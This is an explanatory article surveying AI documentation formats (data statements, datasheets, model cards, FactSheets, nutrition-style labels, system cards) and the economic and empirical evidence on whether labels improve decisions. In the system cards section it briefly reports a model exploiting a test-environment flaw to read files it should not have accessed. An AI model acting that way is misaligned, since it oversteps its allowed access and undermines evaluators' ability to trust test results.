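# Documentation Labels for AI Systems: Model Cards, Datasheets, Nutrition-Style Labels and Whether They Improve Decisions

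## What AI documentation labels are and what they try to convey

A documentation label is a document or mark in a standard format that informs outsiders about an AI system, or about the dataset or model inside it. Labels range from a row of stars for energy use to a 300-page technical report. Developers, the people who build a system, write most of them. The readers may be deployers, who put a system to use in a bank or a hospital, or end users, who work with the system or are affected by its output. Researchers proposed five of the best-known formats in 2018, taking the idea from older industries, such as electronics and food, that already used such sheets and stickers.

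AI systems need documentation because buyers can see so little of how they work. *FactSheets*, an IBM proposal (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), gives the example of a cloud service that transcribes audio recordings. All the computing happens on the supplier's machines, with models the supplier has already trained, and if the service also translates, several models may be running behind one interface. A buyer who tries it on ten recordings learns that it works on those ten, but not which accents it handles badly or whose voices the supplier trained it on. Google's web page *Model Cards* gives the example of a program that names the breed of a dog in a photograph. A buyer could test whether it recognises a dog that is half hidden behind a sofa or seen from an odd angle, but would have to think of those cases first. The developer has usually thought of them already and can use documentation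 to tell buyers how the program handles them.

### Documents about data

Several of the 2018 formats describe datasets, because a model learns from its training data and faults in that data carry over into whatever developers build on it. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a format for collections of speech and text. One example it cites is a sentiment-analysis system, a program that scores how positive a piece of writing is. The system rated reviews of Mexican restaurants as more negative than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings. It had learned its word associations from a large body of text in which "Mexican" tended to appear near negative words, a problem nobody would have noticed from the score for a single review.

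"Data Statements for Natural Language Processing" proposes a schema with nine headings. The writer of a data statement explains why the texts were chosen and which variety of the language they contain (for example, English as spoken in Palo Alto, California, rather than just "English"). The writer also gives the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social position of the speakers and of the annotators, who labelled the texts with judgements such as "hateful". The remaining headings cover the speech situation, genre and topic, recording quality, the origin of any older dataset included in the new one, and any other relevant information. Earlier surveys of two conferences had found that between 33% and 81% of papers did not even name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English. The full statement belongs in the paper that introduces the dataset, and each later paper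 that uses the dataset should include a summary of 60 to 100 words.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a questionnaire designed to fit any kind of data. The name comes from electronics, where every component, however simple, has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in research on unfair algorithms, counts more than fifty questions. They include who paid for the dataset, what it is a sample of (if it is a sample), whether the people in it consented, and whether they could be identified.

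One of a datasheet's two main readers is the person who writes it. Gebru and colleagues hoped that people who read the questions before collecting data would collect it differently. For the same reason, they opposed letting software fill in the datasheet and worded the questions to require more than a yes or no. They also noted that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018), by contrast, automates much of the documentation. It is modelled on the "Nutrition Facts" panel, which a 1990 US law made compulsory on many foods. The label is a web page with up to seven modules. People have to write three of them, which cover basic facts about the file (the only compulsory module), its source, and a description of each column. Software largely produces the other four, which hold simple statistics, plots of one column against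 another, synthetic data from a statistical model of the dataset, and correlations with outside data such as a census. The modules built on plots and correlations can reveal that a column is a proxy for something else, as a postcode can be for income. The label is meant for "data specialists" who are choosing a dataset, and the prototype handled only tables of fewer than 10,000 rows.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides full datasheets and nutrition labels for three widely used datasets. It concludes that doing the same for every dataset in its survey would take too much work, so it introduces a shorter form, the data brief, for the rest.

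### Model cards, and the average that hides a group

A developer can document a dataset carefully and still train a poor model on it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, therefore proposed a one- to two-page record to accompany each trained model. The card has nine sections. The first gives the model's maker, version and type, and the second lists its intended and out-of-scope uses. One sample warning reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", a token being a word or a piece of one. The remaining sections cover factors that might change performance, such as the people, cameras or lighting involved, then the chosen measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and remaining caveats. The training-data section may be thin because companies often treat that information as proprietary.

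The main novelty of model cards is in the results section, where Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break results down by group.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 people. The model is correct for 8,640 of the 9,000 people in group A (96%) and 760 of the 1,000 people in group B (76%). It is correct for 9,400 people overall, so the developer can truthfully advertise 94% accuracy. But its error rate is 24% for group B, six times the 4% rate for group A.

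The overall figure is just a weighted average:

overall accuracy = (share of A × accuracy on A) + (share of B × accuracy on B)

The shares come from the test set, so the 94% depends on who was in the test as well as on the model. A deployer whose customers divide equally between the two groups should expect 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 76, or 86%, from the same model. The deployer can calculate this from the two separate figures but not from the 94% alone.

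Real gaps have been wider than this one. Gebru and colleagues cite a test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women up to 33% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to report results for combinations of traits, such as skin colour and gender, as well as for each trait alone. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which the judges found no discrimination because the company hired both women and Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men in the factory, so Black women had no chance at either job.

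Finer slices contain fewer people, so their results are less certain. With 1,000 people in group B, the usual 95% margin of error around 76% is about 2.6 percentage points. With 50 people it would be about 12 points, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 64% or as high as 88%. A detailed breakdown therefore needs either a large test set or error bars that show the uncertainty, and the model card proposal includes confidence intervals for that reason.

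A single accuracy figure also combines different kinds of mistake. One sample card in the paper describes a smile detector. When it labeled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of real smiles in men than in women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might suit an app that finds "fun moments" in a photo album, where finding a smile matters more than ruling one out. The other card covers two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so a card for one version would misinform users of the other.

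The proposal caught on. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the model card and datasheet papers have each been cited over 2,000 times, and notes that model cards are used on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Neither fact shows how well developers fill the cards in. The contents have also changed. Google's *Explore a model card* gives four broad headings for a typical card today: summary, usage and limitations, implementation, and evaluation, with none specifically for results by group. The intended audience has narrowed too. The 2018 paper proposed cards for engineers, buyers, policymakers, and even people harmed by a model, who might use its card to seek a remedy. Google now describes model cards as technical documents for developers, though it thinks other readers can still find them useful.

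Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that any standard would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards, and they recommended outside audits as well.

### From the model to the service

Two months before the model card paper appeared, Arnold and colleagues at IBM argued that documentation should describe AI services rather than individual models, because customers buy services, which may combine many models and datasets. They point out that a service built from safe components can be unsafe, and that a careful designer can sometimes build a safe service from unsafe components. They add that AI services are mostly made by data scientists and bought by software developers, so buyers may be unable to work out how a service will behave from documents about its components.

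A FactSheet covers the service's purpose, performance, safety (which here includes fairness and explainability), security against deliberate attack, and provenance, meaning how the supplier created and trained it. It again splits performance figures by relevant groups. Riskier uses have longer, more detailed sheets.

Arnold and colleagues based their proposal on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer gives written assurance that a product meets a standard. The manufacturer does the testing, whereas certification requires an independent tester. They recognized that a supplier free to choose the tests may choose ones that make the service look good, so they proposed defining each measure precisely enough that any customer could repeat the test. That might work for an accuracy score on public data, but it is harder to see how a customer would repeat a test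 on data that only the supplier holds.

### Short labels, grades and seals

The documents described so far assume a reader with time and some training. Nutrition-style labels, meaning labels of a page or less with fixed fields, are for readers who lack the time or the training. Twilio, which sells communication software, publishes one for each of several products. Its *AI Nutrition Fact Labels* says the labels are meant to give consumers and businesses a clearer view of "what's in the box".

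Twilio's *AI Nutrition Facts for Conversation Intelligence* is a complete example, for a feature that analyses conversation transcripts. A few of its roughly fifteen fields identify the feature and the OpenAI models that power it. Most of the others concern customer data, such as whether the vendor trains on it, how long the vendor keeps it, and whether the customer can delete it. The "Guardrails" and "Input/Output Consistency" fields are both marked "Yes". The label gives no accuracy figures, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether the analysis is any good.

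The field "Customer Data is Shared with Model Vendor" is marked "No". According to a note underneath, transcripts and prompts do go to the model vendor, but only so that the feature can run. Both statements may be fair under some definition of sharing, but someone who reads only the "No" will understand the label differently from someone who also reads the note. Gebru and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of answer by wording their questions to discourage a plain yes or no.

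Other short formats focus more on harm. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) introduces a card that describes a system's purpose, benefits and risks, the steps taken to address those risks, and a way to file complaints. It is written in plain language for both the general public and experts.

Graded labels compress the information further, to a level on a scale. They are usually modelled on the European Union's energy label for appliances. *The Care Label Concept* (2021) proposes ratings from A to D for machine-learning methods and models. Some ratings rest on expert knowledge about the method, while others come from automatic tests of a particular piece of software, such as a test of the energy it uses per prediction. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) studied similar labels, which show predictive quality next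 to resource use so that non-experts can see the trade-off. They criticize model cards and FactSheets because both remain rather technical and no software can produce them automatically.

Some grades cover values as well as measurements. *From Principles to Practice*, a working paper from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, drew on more than 100 sets of AI ethics guidelines to propose a label that grades six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. The AI Trust Label, based on a specification from the German standards body VDE, gives a product a letter from A to G on each of five similar properties. According to *AI Trust Standard & Label*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, assessors score many indicators, then weight and combine the scores to get each letter. A grade can therefore have the same problem as the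 94% figure, because good scores on several fairness indicators may hide a bad score on one, depending on the weights.

The AI Energy Score is simpler because it measures only energy use. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) describes a scale of one to five stars and a launch list of 166 models across ten tasks. The project tests open models automatically, while closed models go through the same tests in a sealed software environment. OECD's *AI Energy Score* explains that the stars rank a model against the others tested on the same task. In principle, then, an unchanged model could lose a star if more efficient models joined the list.

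A certification label has no scale and shows only that the system passed some standard. If the standard requires 90% accuracy, a system at 91% and a system at 99% carry the same seal. The model in the example above, at 94%, would carry it too unless the standard also set a minimum for each group. The seal's value therefore depends on the text of the standard, which the buyer does not see, and on who did the testing. Who does the testing varies in other industries. Arnold and colleagues note that American makers of many consumer products may declare their own compliance, but an accepted laboratory must test children's products.

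### System cards

The companies that build the most capable AI models have instead moved towards very long documents called system cards. A system card reports on a deployed system, including its safety tests and safeguards, and usually comes out on the day of release. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the concept to Meta and explains how it differs from a model card by comparing the model to a car's engine, which can't go anywhere on its own. Much of what can go wrong depends on the filters, interfaces and connected tools around the model.

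Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, illustrates the point. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with identical weights, but they have different safeguards. Fable blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos will handle for vetted customers. A card that described only the model would be the same for both, so each section of the system card specifies which of the two Anthropic tested.

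The card covers seven areas: catastrophic risk under Anthropic's own safety policy, cybersecurity, handling of harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend), the model's possible welfare, and capabilities. Anthropic reports some unfavorable results, including that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors, and that an outside partner caught it exploiting a flaw in a test environment to read files it should not have accessed. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and used external evaluators for some.

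Developers also sometimes revise these cards after release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and corrected its *System Card* (2026) two days later because some charts carried the wrong model's name. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later added a caution to the alignment section that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Someone who read the card on the first day would have missed this substantial addition.

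The obvious drawback is length. In the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a writer who routinely reads these cards puts the June document at 319 pages and admits to skipping parts. But not all system cards are similar in length or style. Sidhpurwala and colleagues count 22 from Meta that explain, in terms meant for ordinary users, how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. Microsoft publishes similar material as "Transparency Notes", and Google mostly uses "model cards". Because there is no agreed structure, a buyer who wants to compare two companies has to search for matching facts in documents that are organized differently.

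### The formats side by side

| Format | Object described | Length | Main readers | Who writes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement | A collection of speech or text | Long form, plus a summary of 60–100 words | Developers and users of language technology | Dataset creators; later researchers write the summary | No one assigned |
| Datasheet | Any dataset | Over fifty questions | Dataset creators and users | Dataset creators | No one assigned |
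| Dataset Nutrition Label | A table of data | Up to seven modules on a web page | Data specialists | Anyone, with the help of software | No one assigned |
| Model card | A trained model | One to two pages as first proposed | Developers, buyers, policymakers, people affected | Model developer | No one assigned; its inventors recommend audits alongside |
| FactSheet | A whole AI service | Grows with the stakes | Developers who build on the service | Supplier | Supplier, through its own tests |
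| AI Nutrition Facts | One product feature | About fifteen short fields | Business customers and consumers | Vendor | No checker named on the label |
| Graded label | A model or product | A letter or a few stars per property | Buyers comparing products | Rating scheme or its software | Depends on the scheme |
| Certification label | A product that passed a standard | One mark | Buyers and end users | Certifying body, or the maker | An independent body, if certification is third-party |
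| System card | A deployed system | Can exceed 300 pages | Organisations adopting the system, outside experts | Developer | Mostly the developer, with some outside testers |

Shorter labels give readers less to check for themselves. Readers can at least look for gaps and contradictions in a full datasheet, but a seal gives them nothing to examine, so they must rely wholly on whoever awarded it. Although this is a reason to check the shortest labels most strictly, the AI Nutrition Facts row shows that a very short label can come from the vendor alone.

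### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Whether any of these formats helps is a question about their readers, and studies measure "help" in at least four ways.

Comprehension is whether a reader can correctly state or apply the information on a label. Researchers test it with questions that have right answers, such as how often the model errs for a given group. A reader's report that the label was easy to follow does not count, because people can find a label easy and still misunderstand it.

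Trust is the reader's confidence that the system will do its job. According to Fischer and colleagues, users' trust should match how trustworthy the system is. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's real performance. Overtrust means relying on the system more than its performance warrants.

Willingness to use is readiness to buy, adopt or keep using a system. Researchers measure it by stated intentions or actual uptake. It often accompanies trust, but not always. An employee may distrust a program but use it daily because the employer insists, and a manager may find a program too expensive to adopt despite trusting it completely.

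Decision quality is how good the resulting choice is by a known standard, such as the number of correct answers or the money earned. This is presumably what most people hope labels will improve. It is harder to measure than the other outcomes because the researcher has to know which choice was right.

A gain in one of these can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Suppose the model from the earlier example, which is right 96% of the time for group A and 76% for group B, competes with a model that is right 90% of the time for both. Their labels show only overall accuracy, 94% and 90%. A clinic whose patients are split equally between the groups fully understands both labels and buys the 94% model. On the clinic's own patients, that model will be right 86% of the time, while the other would have been right 90% of the time. The clinic chose the worse model because the labels left out accuracy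 by group.

A label can raise trust even when people don't understand it. Fischer and colleagues draw on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory from persuasion research in which people either weigh a message's content or respond to a surface cue, such as the presence of an official-looking mark. A buyer who responds to the cue may feel reassured by a seal without being able to name the standard behind it. Understanding a label can also lower trust, which may be a good sign, since a reader who discovers the 24% error rate for group B ought to trust the model less for that group. In one experiment that Bogucka and colleagues describe, non-experts found a short model card more understandable than a long one, but the short card also made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy to them, so measuring only one of these reactions would have given an incomplete account of the card's effects.

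A label can increase the use of AI systems without improving decisions. Suppose 100 buyers are each considering a system that suits them, and another 100 are each considering one that does not. Without a label, 40 in each group buy. That makes 40 correct purchases and 60 correct refusals, or 100 good decisions out of 200. If every system then carries the same reassuring label and purchases rise to 60 in each group, there are 60 correct purchases and 40 correct refusals. Total purchases have risen by half, but the number of good decisions is still 100.

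## The case that labels help people choose better

A label might help people choose if it separates good systems from bad ones, rather than reassuring buyers about every system. Economists argue that buyers choose badly because sellers know things about a product that buyers don't. On this view, a label that gives buyers this information would help them pick better products. It would also lead sellers to make better products, because buyers could see the difference, and this would benefit even people who never look at a label.

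### Why hidden quality spoils a market

The argument starts from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which takes used cars as its example. An owner who has driven a car for a year knows whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but a buyer looking at it does not.

Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, a set of lecture notes, puts numbers on the problem. Suppose a good used car is worth $2,000 to buyers and a lemon is worth $1,000. Owners will part with a good car for $1,600 and a lemon for $800. If everyone could tell the cars apart, all of them would sell and both sides would gain. Because buyers cannot, they will pay only the average value:

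price buyers will pay = (share of good cars × $2,000) + (share of lemons × $1,000)

If 40% of the cars are lemons, buyers who can't tell which ones they are will pay up to $1,600, which is just enough for owners of good cars to sell. If half are lemons, buyers will pay only up to $1,500, and owners of good cars won't sell. Buyers expect this, so the price drops to between $800 and $1,000 and only lemons are sold. Each unsold good car was worth $400 more to a buyer than to its owner.

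With many grades of quality, the market can disappear altogether. In Akerlof's example, cars range evenly from worthless to excellent, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. At every other price, too, the cars for sale are worth less to buyers on average than the price, so no cars are sold.

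AI suppliers face a version of this problem. A company that collects recordings of many accents and tests its transcription service on all of them spends more than a company that does neither. If buyers can't tell the two services apart, both sell for the same price. Akerlof pointed out that good quality then mainly benefits sellers as a group, by raising average quality, and hardly rewards the seller who paid for it. If the price falls below the cost of careful work, careful companies leave or stop being careful, and average quality drops again. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market for AI systems in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* and call this a "death spiral".

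Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as other ways for sellers to reassure buyers. In their research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) explain why these often fall short. A warranty usually covers outright failure rather than mediocre performance, and experience teaches buyers little if they cannot judge a product even after using it. Many AI systems are difficult to judge in this way. For example, an employer who screens job applicants with software never meets the good candidates the software rejected.

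### How disclosure could solve the problem

Autor describes disclosure as roughly the inverse of the lemons problem, in which bad products lower the price of good ones because sellers have no credible way to show quality. When sellers can credibly show quality, good products lower the price of bad ones, which leads to a process economists call "unraveling".

Suppose five companies sell transcription services that are worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 a month to a buyer. Each company knows the value of its own service. Buyers know only the range, so they will pay the average, $60, for any of the five. An independent laboratory then offers to test any service for free and publish the result.

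1. The $100 company takes the test, because it can then charge $100 instead of $60.
2. The four untested services are now worth $50 on average, so buyers will pay only $50 for them. The $80 company takes the test.
3. The remaining three are worth $40 on average, so the $60 company takes the test.
4. The remaining two are worth $30 on average, so the $40 company takes the test.
5. The last company has nothing to gain from a test, and buyers know that an untested service is worth $20.

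Buyers now know the value of all five services, even though no law required disclosure. Dranove and Jin note that if real markets worked this way, mandatory disclosure would be a needless expense.

A modest fee stops the process early. If the test costs $15, the three best companies still take it. The $40 company would have $25 left after paying, less than the $30 it can charge by staying silent, so it skips the test and buyers can't tell its service from the $20 one. In Autor's own example, a $5,000 appraisal fee keeps cheap paintings from selling at all, because nobody will buy a painting without an appraisal and the gain from selling a cheap one is too small to cover the fee. A fixed audit fee could likewise shut out a small AI company with a sound product.

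The argument also holds only if buyers treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose they still assume that an untested service is worth the overall average of $60. The three companies whose services are worth $60, $40 and $20 then have no reason to take even a free test, and their customers pay $60 for services worth $40 on average. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, watched people play a simple game of this kind. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the other players trusted silence too much unless they received repeated feedback. A hospital that buys diagnostic software once every few years gets very little such feedback.

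Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the full unraveling result. AI products do not completely meet any of them.

| Assumption | Do AI products meet it? |
|---|---|
| Quality has a single, well-defined dimension | No. A system can be accurate but bad for privacy, or safe but wasteful of energy |
| Sellers have complete, private knowledge of their product's quality | Partly. Developers know more than buyers, but their tests miss some failures |
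| Disclosure is free | Not if it includes independent testing |
| There is one seller, or many sellers who do not react to each other | Doubtful for the most capable models, which only a few companies make |
| Buyers will pay something for any improvement | Partly. For some tasks, good enough is enough |
| Buyers all want the same thing | No. The better model for one clinic may be the worse one for another |
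| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful, given how people behave in experiments |
| Buyers know the range of quality on the market | Partly. Public rankings cover well-known models better than the products built on them |

*Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and buyers have different tastes, a company may withhold information even if disclosing it is free. This can happen whether its product is good or bad, because better-informed buyers may be more willing to switch, which can start a price war that both the company and its competitor would rather avoid.

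Another difficulty is that some sellers do not know their own quality. If some companies are silent because they never tested their systems, buyers can no longer infer bad results from silence, and a company with bad results can pass as untested. A law requiring disclosure may make this worse. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever it found. An AI developer that had to publish every safety test might also run fewer tests.

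Sometimes a whole industry withholds information. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were reluctant to disclose long-term harm even when their own brand was less harmful than others, because the subject put people off smoking altogether.

All eight assumptions require that buyers can believe what sellers disclose. If the company with the $20 service can write "$100" on its own label, buyers learn nothing from an honest $100 label and the unraveling never starts. Most AI documentation is self-declared, meaning the maker alone writes it. Erlei and colleagues add that AI suppliers can advertise favourable test scores while under-reporting limitations. The unraveling argument is therefore a weak reason to expect voluntary AI labels to inform buyers. It is more useful for identifying what a label scheme would have to provide, much of which governments have provided for other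 products.

### Grades in restaurant windows

The best-known test of compulsory labels took place in Los Angeles County. In November 1997, a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results on a standard grade card in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had already been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

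Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) followed 13,544 of the restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Customers responded to the cards. Before 1998 a restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score, but afterwards it earned about 5% more with an A than with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%, which suggests that the restaurants responded too.

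Scores can rise without kitchens getting cleaner, because inspectors may become more lenient once a bad grade costs a restaurant money. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness. They reported that the cards had reduced these admissions by 20%, and that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole drop. They concluded that the kitchens had become cleaner.

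This figure became influential. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the illness finding to support grading in 61% of the policy debates the paper identified. New York City set aside $3.2 million for its scheme, raising its food safety budget by roughly 19%.

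But the figure does not hold up well. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grade cards were introduced. Illness in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and was already falling by then. The rest of California, which Jin and Leslie had used for comparison, had no such sharp peak. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California over the original period, admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by about 17% in both places, although the neighbouring counties had not changed their grading. The original method also showed an apparent benefit from grade cards when applied to those counties.

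In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) still maintain that illness in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of southern California is not significant, and suggest that the effects of the cards may have spilled over into nearby counties. A response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, counters that adding two earlier years of data removes any evidence of an effect, and that spillovers would undermine the original comparison too. The critics' case seems stronger, since a result that disappears with two more years of data is a poor basis for policy.

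Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still good evidence that customers paid attention to the grades. But without the hospital figures, it is hard to rule out that inspectors just became more generous. Transparency Policy (2015), a website with case studies of disclosure laws, reports that Daniel Ho had earlier found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York. Customers were clearly more willing to buy from restaurants with an A, but it is much less clear whether this was a better decision, in the sense that they ate safer food.

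Newer evidence is somewhat encouraging. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, found that New York City's rate of salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after the city introduced letter grades, compared with the five years before. As with the Los Angeles comparison, something other than grades may have changed in New York City. *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent Restaurant-Associated Foodborne Illness Outbreaks* linked letter grades to fewer restaurant outbreaks but numerical scores to more, perhaps because a difference of a few points means little to diners. That survey had few respondents, so the contrast is only suggestive.

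A randomized trial would give stronger evidence, but even that is difficult. Ho and colleagues had designed one for Seattle and the surrounding county, and returned to the Los Angeles data only after finding that hospital admissions fluctuate too much for a trial to detect even a 20% effect reliably. Serious failures of AI systems may be just as hard to measure.

### Report cards, food labels and phone apps

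In health care, providers have sometimes improved their scores without improving their care. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 routine patients, of whom 1% die, and 10 very sick patients, of whom 20% die. The overall death rate is about 2.9%. If the surgeon turns away the very sick patients, the published rate falls to 1%. Nobody has received better care, and the people who most needed an operation may not get one.

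Dranove and Jin warn that report cards may encourage hospitals to select their patients. Ho and colleagues report that Dranove and others concluded in 2003 that report cards for heart surgery had left society worse off for this reason. An AI developer could similarly raise its score by declaring the hardest cases "out of scope" and reporting results only for the rest, though sometimes the exclusion would also be an honest warning.

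A label that covers one aspect of quality may also draw effort away from the others. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which firms invest in whatever they must disclose and cut back elsewhere. If a label rates energy use, for example, a developer can earn a better rating by making a model more efficient, even if its answers get slightly worse.

Consumers have often responded only weakly to quality ratings. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Werner and others in which nursing home report cards led patients to choose higher-rated homes, but the effect was "minimal". They also cite Figlio and Lucas, who found that school grades affected house prices in the short term, but that random fluctuation in the grades weakened the effect over time. Dranove and Jin observe that most consumers do not know hospital report cards exist.

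Studies of food labels give the consumer-information view more support. Erlei and colleagues, summarizing earlier studies, report that when nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of good products disclose but makers of bad ones often do not. Compulsory labels reveal the bad attributes too, and the studies found that this shifted demand and left consumers better off. These findings fit the theory fairly well, since voluntary disclosure stops partway down the quality scale and a legal requirement extends it to the remaining products.

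Apple's privacy labels for phone apps are closer to AI labels, since app developers fill them in themselves. Erlei and colleagues cite them as an example of measures meant to inform users that often fail in practice. They attribute this to selective reporting, the mental effort the information demands, and companies' use of complexity to obscure it. A nutrition-style layout evidently does not give a label the legal force of a food label.

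Providers may not improve quality even when buyers get free, relevant information. Jin and Leslie mention a study by Chipty and Witte, which found that agencies that told parents about the quality and prices of local childcare had no effect on how good the childcare was. Disclosure can also lead to improvement through regulators rather than shoppers. Dranove and Jin say that a 2000 American law requiring disclosure of cars' rollover risks helped bring about minimum safety standards five years later.

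### What AI labels share with the successes

Restaurant grades and compulsory food labels are the clearest cases of labels that changed what people bought. Both have few fields and put competing products on a common scale. Customers see them when choosing, and a public authority can punish a business that leaves them off. *Grade pending* (2015) compares New York's restaurant grades with Medicare's Hospital Compare website. It notes that both address the same lack of information, and presents the easily understood restaurant grades as a lesson for hospitals. Because such successes are few and their effects on health are uncertain, these shared features are only a reasonable guess at what makes a label work.

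Brevity is the easiest feature to copy, and many AI labels have it. System cards are the obvious exception.

Some AI labels, such as the AI Energy Score and the AI Trust Label, use a common scale, but model cards usually share only their headings. If one developer reports 94% accuracy on its own test and another reports 91% on a harder one, a buyer learns very little from comparing the two scores.

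People also often don't see an AI system's label when they are choosing. Diners see a restaurant's grade card at the door, but people opening a chatbot rarely come across its system card. Model cards on Hugging Face are better placed because they appear on the page where developers download the model. But many end users don't choose the system they use, because an employer or a hospital has chosen it for them.

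Enforcement is the feature AI labels most often lack. Los Angeles inspectors arrived at random times, and restaurants had no say in what their cards showed. For most AI label formats, nobody is responsible for checking the contents. Adding an inspector is not enough if sellers can choose the most lenient one. Dranove and Jin describe American garages that tested cars' exhaust fumes and could win future business by passing cars that should have failed. Many motor vehicle departments responded by testing the inspectors anonymously.

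*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these difficulties by not relying on developers to write the label. It tested how ten leading language models treat users, using 48,540 simulated conversations with teenage and adult characters, and published the results as "AI nutrition labels". Models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for beneficial behaviour, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. Developers cannot escape a poor score by staying silent, so the scheme does not depend on buyers assuming the worst about those who disclose nothing.

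However, the scores are less reliable than a hygiene inspection. Another AI model judges the conversations, and a majority of the human experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Users also have to visit a separate website to find the labels. Even if the judging were perfect, someone would still have to decide what the grade should measure. One letter grade is enough for restaurant hygiene because nearly every diner wants the same thing from a kitchen. A parent choosing a homework helper and a company choosing a coding assistant may want such different things that a single grade would mislead one of them.

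## The case that documentation works through developers and expert buyers

A second view is that AI labels work much like datasheets for electronic components. An engineer reads the datasheets when choosing parts for a radio, and buyers who never read them still benefit by getting a radio that works. On this view, the public was never the main audience for AI documentation, and it matters little if end users ignore it, provided a few people with training and authority use it well.

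In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should decide whose decisions a report is meant to inform before writing it. A report written for a specific audience doesn't need a single grade that suits both a parent and a software company. Test scores, for example, may be useful to researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. They also note that telling an individual about an app is very different from telling an organisation about the risks of a system it plans to deploy.

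Supporters expect documentation to help in three ways. Developers may notice problems while writing it, procurement and safety teams may use it to compare systems and hold vendors to their claims, and regulators may get a record of what a company built and why. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies. They called these ideas "compelling" but found only limited evidence linking documentation directly to better governance.

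### Making developers notice problems

A datasheet includes a question about whether the people in a dataset consented to being in it. A developer who has copied thousands of photographs from a website may never have considered this, and must find out or admit to not knowing. If the question comes up before anyone collects the data, the developer can still switch to another source with little lost work. A company that discovers a lack of consent after training and selling a model may have to start again.

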